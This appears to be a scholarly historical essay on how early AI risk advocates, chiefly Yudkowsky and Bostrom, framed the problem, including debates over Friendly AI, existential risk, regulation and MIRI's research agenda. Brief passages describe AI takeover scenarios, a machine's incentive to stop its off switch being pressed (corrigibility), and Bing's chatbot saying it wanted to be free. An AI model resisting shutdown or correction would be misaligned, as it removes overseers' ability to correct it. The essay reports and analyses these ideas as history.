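- The institute's scenario required a sudden jump from ordinary software to a machine of overwhelming power. More limited programs might change the world so much beforehand that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless above 90 per cent as well.

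Yudkowsky replied that calling a program a tool did not make it much easier to design safely. He argued that a machine that only recommends plans is still dangerous if the plans are too complicated for anyone to check, and that building it would take the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. One of the best replies came from a systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post. He said that once a program he had written reliably gave him the right answer, he soon let it act on that answer because he was tired of doing so by hand.

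AI companies did much the same in the 2020s, first selling programs that answered questions and then letting them run code and use other software. Karnofsky was right that useful general systems could begin as tools, but they did not stay that way, as the administrator had predicted. The third objection has held up only in part. Engineers trained these systems on enormous quantities of text and never wrote down a utility function for them, so much of the theory of 2012 did not apply directly. But it still matters whether an AI's goals match what people want.

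Karnofsky was at least as critical of the organization. He thought it had few impressive endorsements for such important claims, and had passed up chances to test itself by doing something outsiders would recognize as an achievement. In his view, its staff and supporters believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational, and tended to blame other people's poor reasoning when an argument failed to convince. The organization said its goal was to develop Friendly AI, yet its staff spent most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. A former contractor had also stolen $118,803 in 2009, when the year's budget was $541,080. An intern, Amy Willey, discovered the theft that November.

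He considered the cause promising but concluded that donors who cared about it should withhold their money from the institute for now, perhaps keeping it in a fund reserved for reducing existential risk.

### Muehlhauser's reply and the reforms

Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, agreed that many of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence. He wrote that he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he started as an intern in April 2011. After he became executive director, he telephoned the institute's advisers, and most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Much of what the institute lacked, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, was covered in a beginner's guide to running a charity.

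He said that since September 2011 the institute had gained the plan and the database, begun publishing monthly progress reports and tracking its projects' costs, and assigned several people to check its bank accounts. Despite his doubts about journals, he expected the institute to produce more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. In its 2011 appeal for donations, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, the institute had already reported seven outside research associates and plans to publish a list of open problems.

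Muehlhauser defended the institute against the charge that its activities did not match its goals. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that until recently the institute had had neither. The Summit, the blog and the Harry Potter story were, in his account, ways of getting them. This is a reasonable description of what those activities achieved, but they were probably less planned than it suggests. The founders acquired a movement partly because they could not build an AI, which had been their original aim.

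Donations to the institute rose by half in 2012 despite Karnofsky's advice against giving, and his post became the most popular ever on *Less Wrong*, according to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. Readers whom Yudkowsky had taught to value criticism apparently valued Karnofsky's and kept giving. The reforms may have reassured them.

The institute also changed its audience. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and machines that reason about themselves, the first of a series for mathematicians and computer scientists. In December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that ran courses on new technology, and in January 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013) that by October 2013 the staff were looking for technical people who might come to a workshop, and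 that one participant was still developing a result from the first workshop.

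## The terms "Friendly AI" and "existential risk"

Kingdon noticed that people who agreed on the facts of a problem could still classify it differently, and that the classification largely determined what they did next. One of his examples was the difficulty disabled people had getting around American cities. Officials who saw this as a transport problem looked for a cheap way to move passengers, such as subsidized taxis or vans that people could book by telephone. Those who saw it as a civil rights problem wanted lifts in subway stations, because separate vans looked to them like segregation.

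Knaggård makes a similar point about frames, the stories people tell about a condition. A frame includes why the problem arose, who is to blame and what anyone can do about it, so some remedies become unthinkable before anyone proposes them. Around 2000 the usual story about dangerous machines came from films in which robots resent their masters and revolt. People who accepted this story wanted guards and off switches, while people who found it silly could dismiss the whole subject. Yudkowsky and Bostrom offered terms with different stories behind them. Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" was something for programmers to build, and Bostrom's "existential risk" was a class of dangers that included both AI and nuclear war.

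### Friendliness as the only final goal

In September 2000 Yudkowsky took a break from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a small companion paper. Eight months later, in a message to a mailing list titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he said the paper had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the document. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), the edition he published that June, opens with praise from Drexler and from Goertzel, who had not yet joined the institute.

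Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean the task of getting "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" from a system that can make plans in the real world. The system had to keep acting this way after it rewrote itself and became far more intelligent than its makers. He therefore ruled out any method that relied on the machine's ignorance or limited intelligence, and he assumed that nobody could restrain it by force.

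Yudkowsky explained this kind of caution with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. Forecasters who expected AI to improve slowly were cautious in the accountant's sense. Yudkowsky wanted designers to plan for a machine that went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, and therefore to leave no mistake in the first version that they could not repair. He also thought such a rapid rise was the most likely outcome.

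Yudkowsky's design depended on a distinction between supergoals, which a machine pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues only because it predicts that they will serve a supergoal. Friendliness would be the only supergoal. The machine would improve its own code because a more capable Friendly machine could do more good, and it would not pursue improvements that did not serve that end. Yudkowsky thought programmers were never justified in making self-improvement a second supergoal, even to be sure that the machine took it seriously. He reasoned that if the programmers wanted self-improvement for the sake of humanity, the machine should want it for the same reason.

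Readers often asked how to stop a self-modifying machine from changing its goals, and he replied that they should not try. His example was Gandhi, who could have become evil but cared about people and could see that they would suffer if he did. A machine with the goal of being Friendly would likewise judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, and would reject a change that made it Unfriendly.

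The same reasoning implies that a machine with bad goals would try to keep them, so much depends on the programmers' first attempt. Yudkowsky expected them to make mistakes. He put less effort into listing good behaviour than into describing a machine whose goal was to learn what good behaviour was. Such a machine would treat its programmers' statements about Friendliness as fallible evidence and later correct their errors. But he offered definitions and diagrams, not a working program, and he admitted that he had chosen the probabilities in one diagram arbitrarily. A doctoral student in 2001 would have had trouble getting a publishable result from this work.

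### Neither rebellion nor Asimov's laws

Yudkowsky devoted much of the document to arguing against expecting machines to have human motives. Among early humans, he wrote, status in the tribe affected who got food and mates, so people evolved to resent low status and sometimes to overthrow the chief. They also evolved to overestimate themselves. In his example, four equally able people want to be chief, and the one who sincerely overestimates his own ability can make the best promises without lying. He argued that instincts like these are elaborate mechanisms that took millions of years to evolve and would not appear in source code by accident.

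A machine could still kill everyone, but without resentment. Yudkowsky borrowed a closer comparison from a comic novel by Terry Pratchett, in which a golem polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper because nobody has told it to stop. His more serious example was an AI that converts the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Russell and Norvig's textbook credits a version of this example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, so later writers who use it may not have read Yudkowsky.

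The best-known remedy also came from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. Yudkowsky regarded these laws as a literary device. If programmers impose a rule that conflicts with the rest of a machine's thinking, he argued, they will need a second rule to protect the first, and more rules to stop the machine from getting around both. Eventually, he thought, they will fear every increase in its intelligence. He wanted a machine that had no wish to do what the laws forbid.

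In his argument about motives, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would design the mind themselves. Engineers instead trained the language models of the 2020s on text by people who have all the instincts he described. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it was tired of its rules, wanted to be free and loved him. The chatbot probably had no motive for saying these things. But nobody had programmed it to say them or bred it for resentment, and Yudkowsky's argument gave no reason to expect them.

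The term "Friendly AI" also made the people who write the software responsible for safety. Yudkowsky thought legislators could do little, because no court could check whether a machine was Friendly. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write well-organized code, which would mostly produce code that looked well organized. He also wrote that Joy's plea that "we" give up dangerous technologies assumed a united humanity, and he suggested testing the idea on nuclear weapons first. If he was right, the best remedy was to support a project to build Friendly AI, and the Singularity Institute was asking donors to fund one.

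### "AI safety" and "alignment"

The word "Friendly" caused some of the confusion that Yudkowsky was trying to clear up. It ordinarily suggests friendship, though he capitalized it to mark a technical term and explained that it did not mean copying human friendship. The institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), had to begin by contrasting Friendly machines with the hostile ones in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, which reminded readers of those films. The term was also tied to Yudkowsky's theory about a kind of machine that did not exist, so it was of no use to a researcher trying to keep a robot from bumping into people.

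Yudkowsky did not always use the term "Friendly AI". In the abstract of their 2011 book chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Bostrom described the task as ensuring that AI "operates safely" as it approaches human intelligence. In November 2014 Stuart Russell called for AI that was provably aligned with human values, and within weeks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had put "Aligning" in the title of its research agenda. "AI safety" became more respectable in 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed faults such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to finish faster.

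The reasons for the change were probably practical. Engineers already used "safety" when discussing bridges and aircraft, and they could apply it to existing programs. "Alignment" describes a relation between a machine's goals and people's wishes without suggesting affection. Researchers could use either term without accepting Yudkowsky's forecast or his design. His own institute also adopted the new terms, so the decline of "Friendly AI" does not show that researchers had rejected the idea.

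By 2026, people used "Friendly AI" mainly when writing about the earlier period. "AI safety" had become an official term, though its official status was not settled. The British government opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023 but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### Bostrom's grid and the four classes

Bostrom's term "existential risk" has lasted better than "Friendly AI". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) begins by sorting risks into six categories according to their scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). It gives an example of each category.

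| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He used "terminal" just as broadly for a single person. Like death, permanent brain damage or a life sentence in prison counted as terminal because it destroys the chance of the life that person hoped for. A world war or a ten-year Nazi empire would not qualify as an existential disaster, however horrible, if humanity could eventually recover.

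Nick Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, with names taken from T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men* or made up to match. The definitions of three classes refer to posthumans, beings with far greater capacities than present humans.

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that wipe out intelligent life. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it makes anyone ill.
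- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to become posthuman. Civilization might collapse after using up the easily mined coal and oil, and the survivors could then lack the fuel to rebuild industry.
- **Shrieks** produce a posthuman world that achieves only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. Somebody might copy a human mind into a computer, where it improved itself, seized power and ran everything to suit itself.
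- **Whimpers** are slow declines after a posthuman civilization has arisen. A race to colonize space might favour settlers who spend everything they have on sending out more ships, until nothing else that people value is left.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears on the list twice, as a "bang" if the machine destroys humanity and as a "shriek" if it takes over and carries out mistaken goals.

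### What the class did for AI

Bostrom listed eleven kinds of bang, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were, though he said the ranking was only a basis for discussion. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Asteroids were tenth. He cited an impact rate for them of about one object more than a kilometre across every half a million years, but for superintelligence he gave a short paragraph and the example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator.

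Bostrom justified the comparison by treating risk as dependent on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some of the physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but he counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the people who had to decide could not be certain at the time. A later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), compares this kind of risk to entering a cave without knowing whether it contains a hungry lion.

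That paper also explains why a reassuring calculation may not settle whether an experiment is safe. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth. If there is one chance in a thousand that their work contains a serious mistake, and one in a thousand that the experiment would then destroy the Earth, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of about one in a million, which is a thousand times the risk they calculated.

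This reasoning helped the advocates of AI risk considerably. They had no measurements or past cases to prove that the danger was real, but they could now ask critics to show that it was negligible. They could also argue that AI, like nuclear war, could cause a disaster that happens only once, so people could not learn to manage it by trial and error as they had with fires, epidemics and car accidents. A philosopher or donor who already worried about nuclear war therefore had a reason to ask about AI.

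Placing AI on a list with nuclear war did not supply any evidence about AI. Almost any imaginable catastrophe can be called a risk until somebody rules it out, so the argument depends on how probable the catastrophe is, and Bostrom's estimates were personal judgements. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. The other entries on the list could also make the risk from AI less credible, and a computer scientist who saw machine intelligence just below the possibility that we live in a simulation that gets shut down might reasonably have stopped reading.

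### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

In 2003 Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper about what is at stake if humanity can eventually settle other star systems. He estimated that the local supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars, and assumed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling them loses about a hundred trillion potential human lives. This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, which many transhumanists already wanted.

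Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion by comparing the loss from delay with the loss from extinction. If a settled universe would produce the same amount of value, *V*, every year for a billion years, and the stars will burn out at the same time no matter when people start settling it, then a delay of *d* years loses *d* × *V*. A cut of one percentage point in the risk of extinction gains 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × *V*, or ten million times *V*, which equals the loss from a delay of ten million years.

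The acceptable delay grows in proportion to the length of the future, so for a future of ten billion years it would be a hundred million years. Doubt about survival also favours waiting, because a delay loses nothing if humanity dies out anyway. If humanity had a 75 per cent chance of surviving and could raise it to 76, the acceptable delay would be 0.01 ÷ 0.76 of a billion years, or about 13 million years. Nobody is proposing to wait that long for superintelligence, and the calculation suggests that a few decades spent making it safe would be a small sacrifice.

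This conclusion was for utilitarians who count it as a loss if possible future people never exist. Someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to hurry, because most of them will be dead in eighty years unless medicine improves a great deal. Bostrom had already written in 2002 that on such a view even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later could count as an existential disaster, though he did not try to settle the question.

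By 2013 Bostrom was using the numbers more aggressively. If Earth held a billion people for another billion years, and each lived a hundred years, there would be 10^16 lives. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point was therefore worth at least a hundred million lives. He then counted minds that might run on computers, which raised the total to 10^52 lives of ordinary length, and gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right. He concluded that even a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His premises actually give a figure ten billion times larger, though the error does not affect his argument.

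In practice, nobody can tell whether a grant or a paper has changed the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or even whether it has raised or lowered the risk. Bostrom recommended maximizing the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe, a principle called maxipok, but he treated it as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute command and said that there are other moral ends.

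The phrase "astronomical waste", the title of Bostrom's paper, has changed meaning. Bostrom meant the loss from delay, but writers now usually mean the loss from extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective charity. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the newer meaning.

### Objections to "existential risk"

Under Bostrom's definition, a peaceful world of farmers that lasted until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would be an existential disaster, because it would never have become posthuman. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, the literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that this makes a posthuman future obligatory. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) adds that no fact can settle what "potential" means. An anarchist who wants people to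 go back to hunting and gathering might say that doing so would fulfil humanity's potential.

In 2013 Bostrom reworded the definition to refer to the potential for "desirable" development. He replaced his four classes with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, and described the goal as technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. He argued that a mature civilization could support astronomical numbers of long and happy lives. This does not answer someone who denies that having more people makes a world better, so the objection to counting stagnation as a disaster still stands. That objection has little bearing on the worry about AI, because a machine that killed everyone would be as bad for the farmers as for would-be posthumans. The wider charge that the subject is transhumanism under another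 name concerns the advocates' origins more than the definition.

Schuster and Woods are angrier about how high Bostrom sets the threshold for existential risk. Genocide, slavery and the world wars all fall below it, and Bostrom called the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already lived through much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. They also argue that a genocide should meet Bostrom's own definition, because its perpetrators want to permanently change what it is to be human.

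Bostrom had said in 2002 that calling a risk endurable did not make it acceptable. In 2013 he gave a fuller defence by quoting the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys a future that could be vastly longer than all of history so far. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom would count a genocidal regime as an existential risk if it took over the world and could never be removed, and his list includes both a crunch and a shriek of that kind. Schuster and Woods overlook this when they write that an existential disaster could be verified only after everybody was gone.

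Their argument is therefore weak as a criticism of the definition, since a term for threats to humanity's whole future does not have to cover every great evil. It is stronger as a criticism of the arithmetic, because anyone who took the 2013 figures at face value would prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to preventing a genocide.

Torres found a more technical fault. Writers use "existential risk" both for threats to the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life and, more often, simply for threats to the human species. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees helped to found, used it in the narrower sense on its website. Each sense has an awkward consequence:

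- If people evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. On the narrow definition this is an existential disaster, although it sounds desirable.
- Suppose somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, whose copies become superintelligent, kill all humans and then flourish across the galaxy. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and done very well, so on the broad definition there has been no existential disaster.

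The second case matters for AI. Moravec regarded robots as humanity's natural heirs, and on the broad definition he could describe their taking over as a success. Bostrom's own list has the same problem. He put hostile superintelligence among the bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, but the superintelligence itself would survive. The word "desirable" in his 2013 definition addresses this, because a galaxy full of murderous fanatics could count as a flawed realization. But it also makes the definition depend on people's values, as does Torres's proposal to ask whether the catastrophe strikes the present population or any future population that we care about. Until writers settle on one meaning, two people who give different probabilities of existential risk may be estimating different things.

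### How far the vocabulary spread

To show how neglected human extinction was as a research subject, Bostrom reported in 2013 that the academic database Scopus listed fewer than 50 papers on it and 900 on dung beetles. When Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020, the database listed 2,103 papers about dung beetles and 100 about human extinction. Both counts had slightly more than doubled, so the ratio between them had barely changed. A search for "existential risk" returned a little over 100 papers, 18 years after the term was introduced.

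They also searched for "genocide" and found 7,166 papers, which supports their complaint that the subject looked neglected partly because Bostrom searched for his own terms. The counts are weak evidence about AI in particular, and end before the surge of public interest that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Many scholars in the field had already moved to the broader term "global catastrophic risk", which Bostrom and Ćirković used for their 2008 collection. Legislators also found a lower threshold easier to work with. A 2025 California law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A court can apply that test, but it could hardly decide whether an accident had curtailed the potential of intelligent life.

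In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed. They used the word "extinction", where Bostrom might have written "existential risk", and said that reducing this risk from AI should be "a global priority". The other dangers they named were pandemics and nuclear war, both of which Bostrom had listed in 2002.

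## Offering a research programme instead of policy proposals

The signers of the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk asked for no law, agency or treaty. People warning about AI risk had rarely made such requests since 2001. Kingdon's typical policy entrepreneur already has a solution, as the airline economists did, and waits for a problem it might solve. Yudkowsky and Bostrom instead started with a problem, and they mainly offered a list of questions that needed research.

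### Why they did not ask for laws

The most obvious reason for offering research instead of policy proposals was that nobody knew what a law should require. In a May 2003 message, Yudkowsky accepted that there might be rules so simple that a programmer could follow them and be safe without deeply understanding intelligence, but he said that writing them was "certainly beyond my present ability".

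Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would do harm. In a review of policies in *Creating Friendly AI*, he gave regulation and relinquishment a minus sign. He gave a plus sign to "selective support", which meant choosing a technology and helping it along. He expected the brightest researchers to run the most advanced projects and to be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He therefore thought a review board would help only if it understood the problem better than at least one leading project did, and that it would impose its ideas on all the other projects too. He predicted that Congress would choose measures that sounded strict, such as Asimov laws that a machine could not override.

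Bans also worried Yudkowsky because he thought delay would let less and less skilful people build an AI. Faster computers reduce the insight needed to build one, he argued, because people can find by brute force what they cannot design, but they don't help anyone work out how to make an AI Friendly. If governments outlawed the research, law-abiding projects would stop while chips kept improving, and the lead would pass to a fringe group or a rogue state. He guessed that once computing power was abundant, humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

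This argument assumes that theorists would learn little about Friendliness during the delay, although a ban on building AI would not necessarily stop research on how to make it safe. Yudkowsky expected that a ban would hinder this research in practice by driving projects into secrecy and crippling academic discussion.

He also needed AI researchers to do the work, and feared that a public campaign against AI would prejudice them against anyone who talked about AI's dangers. Selective support suited a new institute with a few backers and a mailing list, because each supporter helps immediately, while a campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough votes. This conclusion was convenient for people without political influence, but that does not make it wrong.

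### What the early documents asked for

In its guidelines on Friendly AI, which Timelines Wiki dates to 14 June 2001, the Singularity Institute asked anyone building a general AI to adopt certain design features voluntarily. One was that the machine should model the process that created it, so that it could judge which parts of that process were valid. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a more concrete example, called controlled ascent, though no program in 2001 came close to needing it. The machine counts the improvements it makes to itself while no programmer is watching. After 50,000 it stops seeking more and calls the programmers, and if it reaches 51,000 it suspends itself until they arrive.

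The institute asked others for money or help spreading the theory. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) had already introduced Yudkowsky to *Wired*'s online readers in April 2001 as a young man with an "undeniably unusual pursuit".

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom addressed scholars and governments, calling for research on existential risks, greater public awareness, and an international arrangement for sharing the costs of reducing these risks. He suggested more money for asteroid surveys, larger stocks of antidotes, and a watchdog that could order reviews of hazardous physics experiments.

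Bostrom's most coercive proposal was about nanotechnology. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, that designs for destructive replicators were already on the internet, and that a defence against them would take much longer to build. Other laboratories would soon have assemblers too. Responsible nations would agree to limit and monitor their use, then press other countries to join. If persuasion failed, Bostrom thought a powerful nation or a coalition would have to use force, before an attack and without the consent of the country concerned. It should use no more force than necessary and might owe that country's people compensation. He was in effect arguing for softening up the public for preventive war. He wanted people to consider the case in advance, because democracies would otherwise hesitate, and waiting for a demonstration of the danger might be fatal.

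He proposed nothing similar for AI. Instead, he offered differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, governments would support vaccines and delay work on weapons. The idea only requires changing the order in which technologies arrive, not stopping any of them for ever.

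It is hard to decide which technologies are protective. Bostrom counted superintelligence among those worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. This argument holds only if the superintelligence is safe. Ten years later, in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser applied the distinction within AI, and recommended speeding up safety research and slowing capabilities research.

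In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a Friendly AI should aim at. He distinguished a person's decision from what he called their volition. If a man wants a diamond that is in box B but asks for box A because he believes it is there, his decision is for A, but in a sense he wants B. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

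The proposal was partly meant to keep politics out of the design. If the machine were built to serve everyone's extrapolated wishes, no group would have reason to fight over what the programmers put into it. Yudkowsky had told the mailing list the year before that people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because none of them knew how to give it any values reliably. So he asked programmers to solve a technical problem and everybody else not to argue about the outcome. But he had no method for computing the extrapolation, and people might still disagree after thinking longer.

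In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, drafted by 2006, Yudkowsky explained his choice to academics who studied other catastrophes, in terms close to Kingdon's. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. Some fail if a single person defects, some need a majority of voters or legislators, and some need only a concentrated local effort. He thought majority strategies could work given decades, but warned that history books omit the many movements that failed. He preferred local strategies, and thought it easier to raise a hundred million dollars for research than to achieve global political change.

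The Singularity Institute's staff held the same view around 2010. Their *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that a treaty restricting AI would be very hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it. In the same period, John McGinnis, an American law professor, suggested that the government fund Friendly AI through panels of scientists, as it funds medical research. A 2013 copy of Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* contrasts his proposal with the institute's general avoidance of government involvement.

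### The regulation that Bill Hibbard drafted

One reader of the guidelines, Bill Hibbard, did ask for a law. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted machines to learn what makes people happy and to value that above all. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute had overlooked politics. He wrote that the most dangerous machines would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organizations, not on researchers' desks. Corporations would build them to seek profit and governments to seek power, whatever the researchers intended. He argued that only a public movement and an agency with enforcement powers could make those organizations protect everyone else.

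Yudkowsky replied that this assumed a different kind of AI, one that improved gradually and whose values an official could determine from its design. He worried about accidents caused by people who did not understand what they were building, and he did not think an inspector would understand it either. Hibbard answered that Americans already relied on officials to check the design of nuclear reactors. On 26 May Yudkowsky posed a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable".

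Three days later Hibbard posted a proposal. It covered any machine that could learn and could perform more than about 10^15 operations per second, his rough upper limit for human intelligence. Such a machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness. Hibbard offered a strict and a milder way to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build these machines, with several competing designs. Under the milder version, private projects could get licences but would have inspectors working inside their design teams.

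Hibbard expected that illegal projects would be exposed by their need for computers and experts. He noted that anyone could buy chips but few factories made them, so manufacturers could build in a mechanism that stopped powerful chips from working together in large clusters without an inspection certificate. The most powerful chips could go only to certified sites. Treaties and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would deal with other countries. He listed ways the plan could fail, including Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations, and admitted that he had no experience of law enforcement.

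Hibbard did not want Congress to pass the rule in 2003, because he thought regulation would be counter-productive until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. He thought frightened voters would then demand it. In Kingdon's terms, he was preparing a proposal for a policy window he expected to open later.

There is no sign that any official considered Hibbard's draft, and most members of SL4, the mailing list he sent it to, wanted AI left unregulated, as he had noted himself. After the institute published its 2004 theory, Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the institute still advised people to ignore politics and had no way to stop anyone else from building a dangerous machine. He also predicted that the government would seize the institute's work if it succeeded, citing officials' attempt to silence a Wisconsin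 professor who invented an encryption device in the 1970s. That precedent is weak, because the officials withdrew their secrecy order within months.

Yudkowsky paid more attention to Hibbard's proposed goal than to his proposed agency. He used the goal as an example of one gone wrong in the draft of his 2006 chapter, and Hibbard objected at the time. He used it again in the 2008 blog post *Magical Categories*. In 2012 the Singularity Institute gave Hibbard a prize for a technical paper on AI safety. Hibbard continued his political campaign mostly alone. His website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists letters he sent to the *New York Times* in 2017, at least one of which the newspaper did not print, and a short video for a policy group at Harvard.

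Hibbard was persistent, but he never had an institute, a donor or a staff, so his failure does not show that a better-funded campaign for regulation would also have failed.

### The technical agenda and the 2015 letter

In December 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a technical agenda for mathematicians and computer scientists. They looked for problems that would remain even with unlimited computing power. They compared their work to chess, for which Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited time could play a perfect game. Engineers then spent almost fifty years finding shortcuts good enough to beat the world champion. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody could yet write down even an impractical method, like Shannon's, for building a safe superintelligence.

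One of their research problems was how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Another was how a machine could justifiably trust a more intelligent successor whose decisions it could not predict in detail. A third, which they called corrigibility, was how to build a machine that lets people correct it. A machine that loses points when someone presses its off switch has a reason to prevent that, while one that gains points has a reason to get someone to press it. The obvious fixes also turned out to have flaws.

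A mathematician could work on these problems without needing anything from legislators, and could publish partial results. This was a considerable advance on *Creating Friendly AI*, though the problems were far from what most AI researchers worked on.

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded in 2014, made the appeal that reached those researchers. In early January 2015 it brought AI researchers, economists and AI risk advocates together in Puerto Rico. Timelines Wiki lists MIRI as a co-organizer. An open letter followed within days. Its signatories recommended more research to make AI robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and did not ask for restrictions on anyone's work.

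Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the accompanying list of research priorities. Its first part was about the near future, and included unemployment, liability for accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. It then divided the technical work into four kinds:

- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification;
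- validity, or checking that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway;
- security against attackers;
- control, or keeping people able to correct a system that has gone wrong.

The section on the long term used the same four headings and cited work by MIRI and Bostrom. It also quoted a 2009 panel of leading AI researchers. Most of the panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion but still thought more research on the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, so readers who shared their doubts could also see a reason to sign.

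Thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research. The institute received nearly 300 applications and in July announced about $7 million for 37 projects, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. MIRI received $250,000, and Bostrom received $1.5 million for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge. Other grants funded a Carnegie Mellon project on programs that explain their decisions, and studies of AI's economic effects and of human control over weapons.

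### What the tactic gained

LeCun is the best evidence that the tactic worked for recruiting support. He often said that fears of a machine takeover were misguided, but he could sign the letter because it committed him only to the view that AI should do what people want. For the same reason, his signature is weak evidence of concern.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed, but Hinton did not, and LeCun publicly rejected it. More of the field's leaders had supported the institute's earlier letter, which asked for research. But the letters differed in more than their requests, since by 2023 a pause would have cost companies a great deal of money and the researchers' own opinions had changed.

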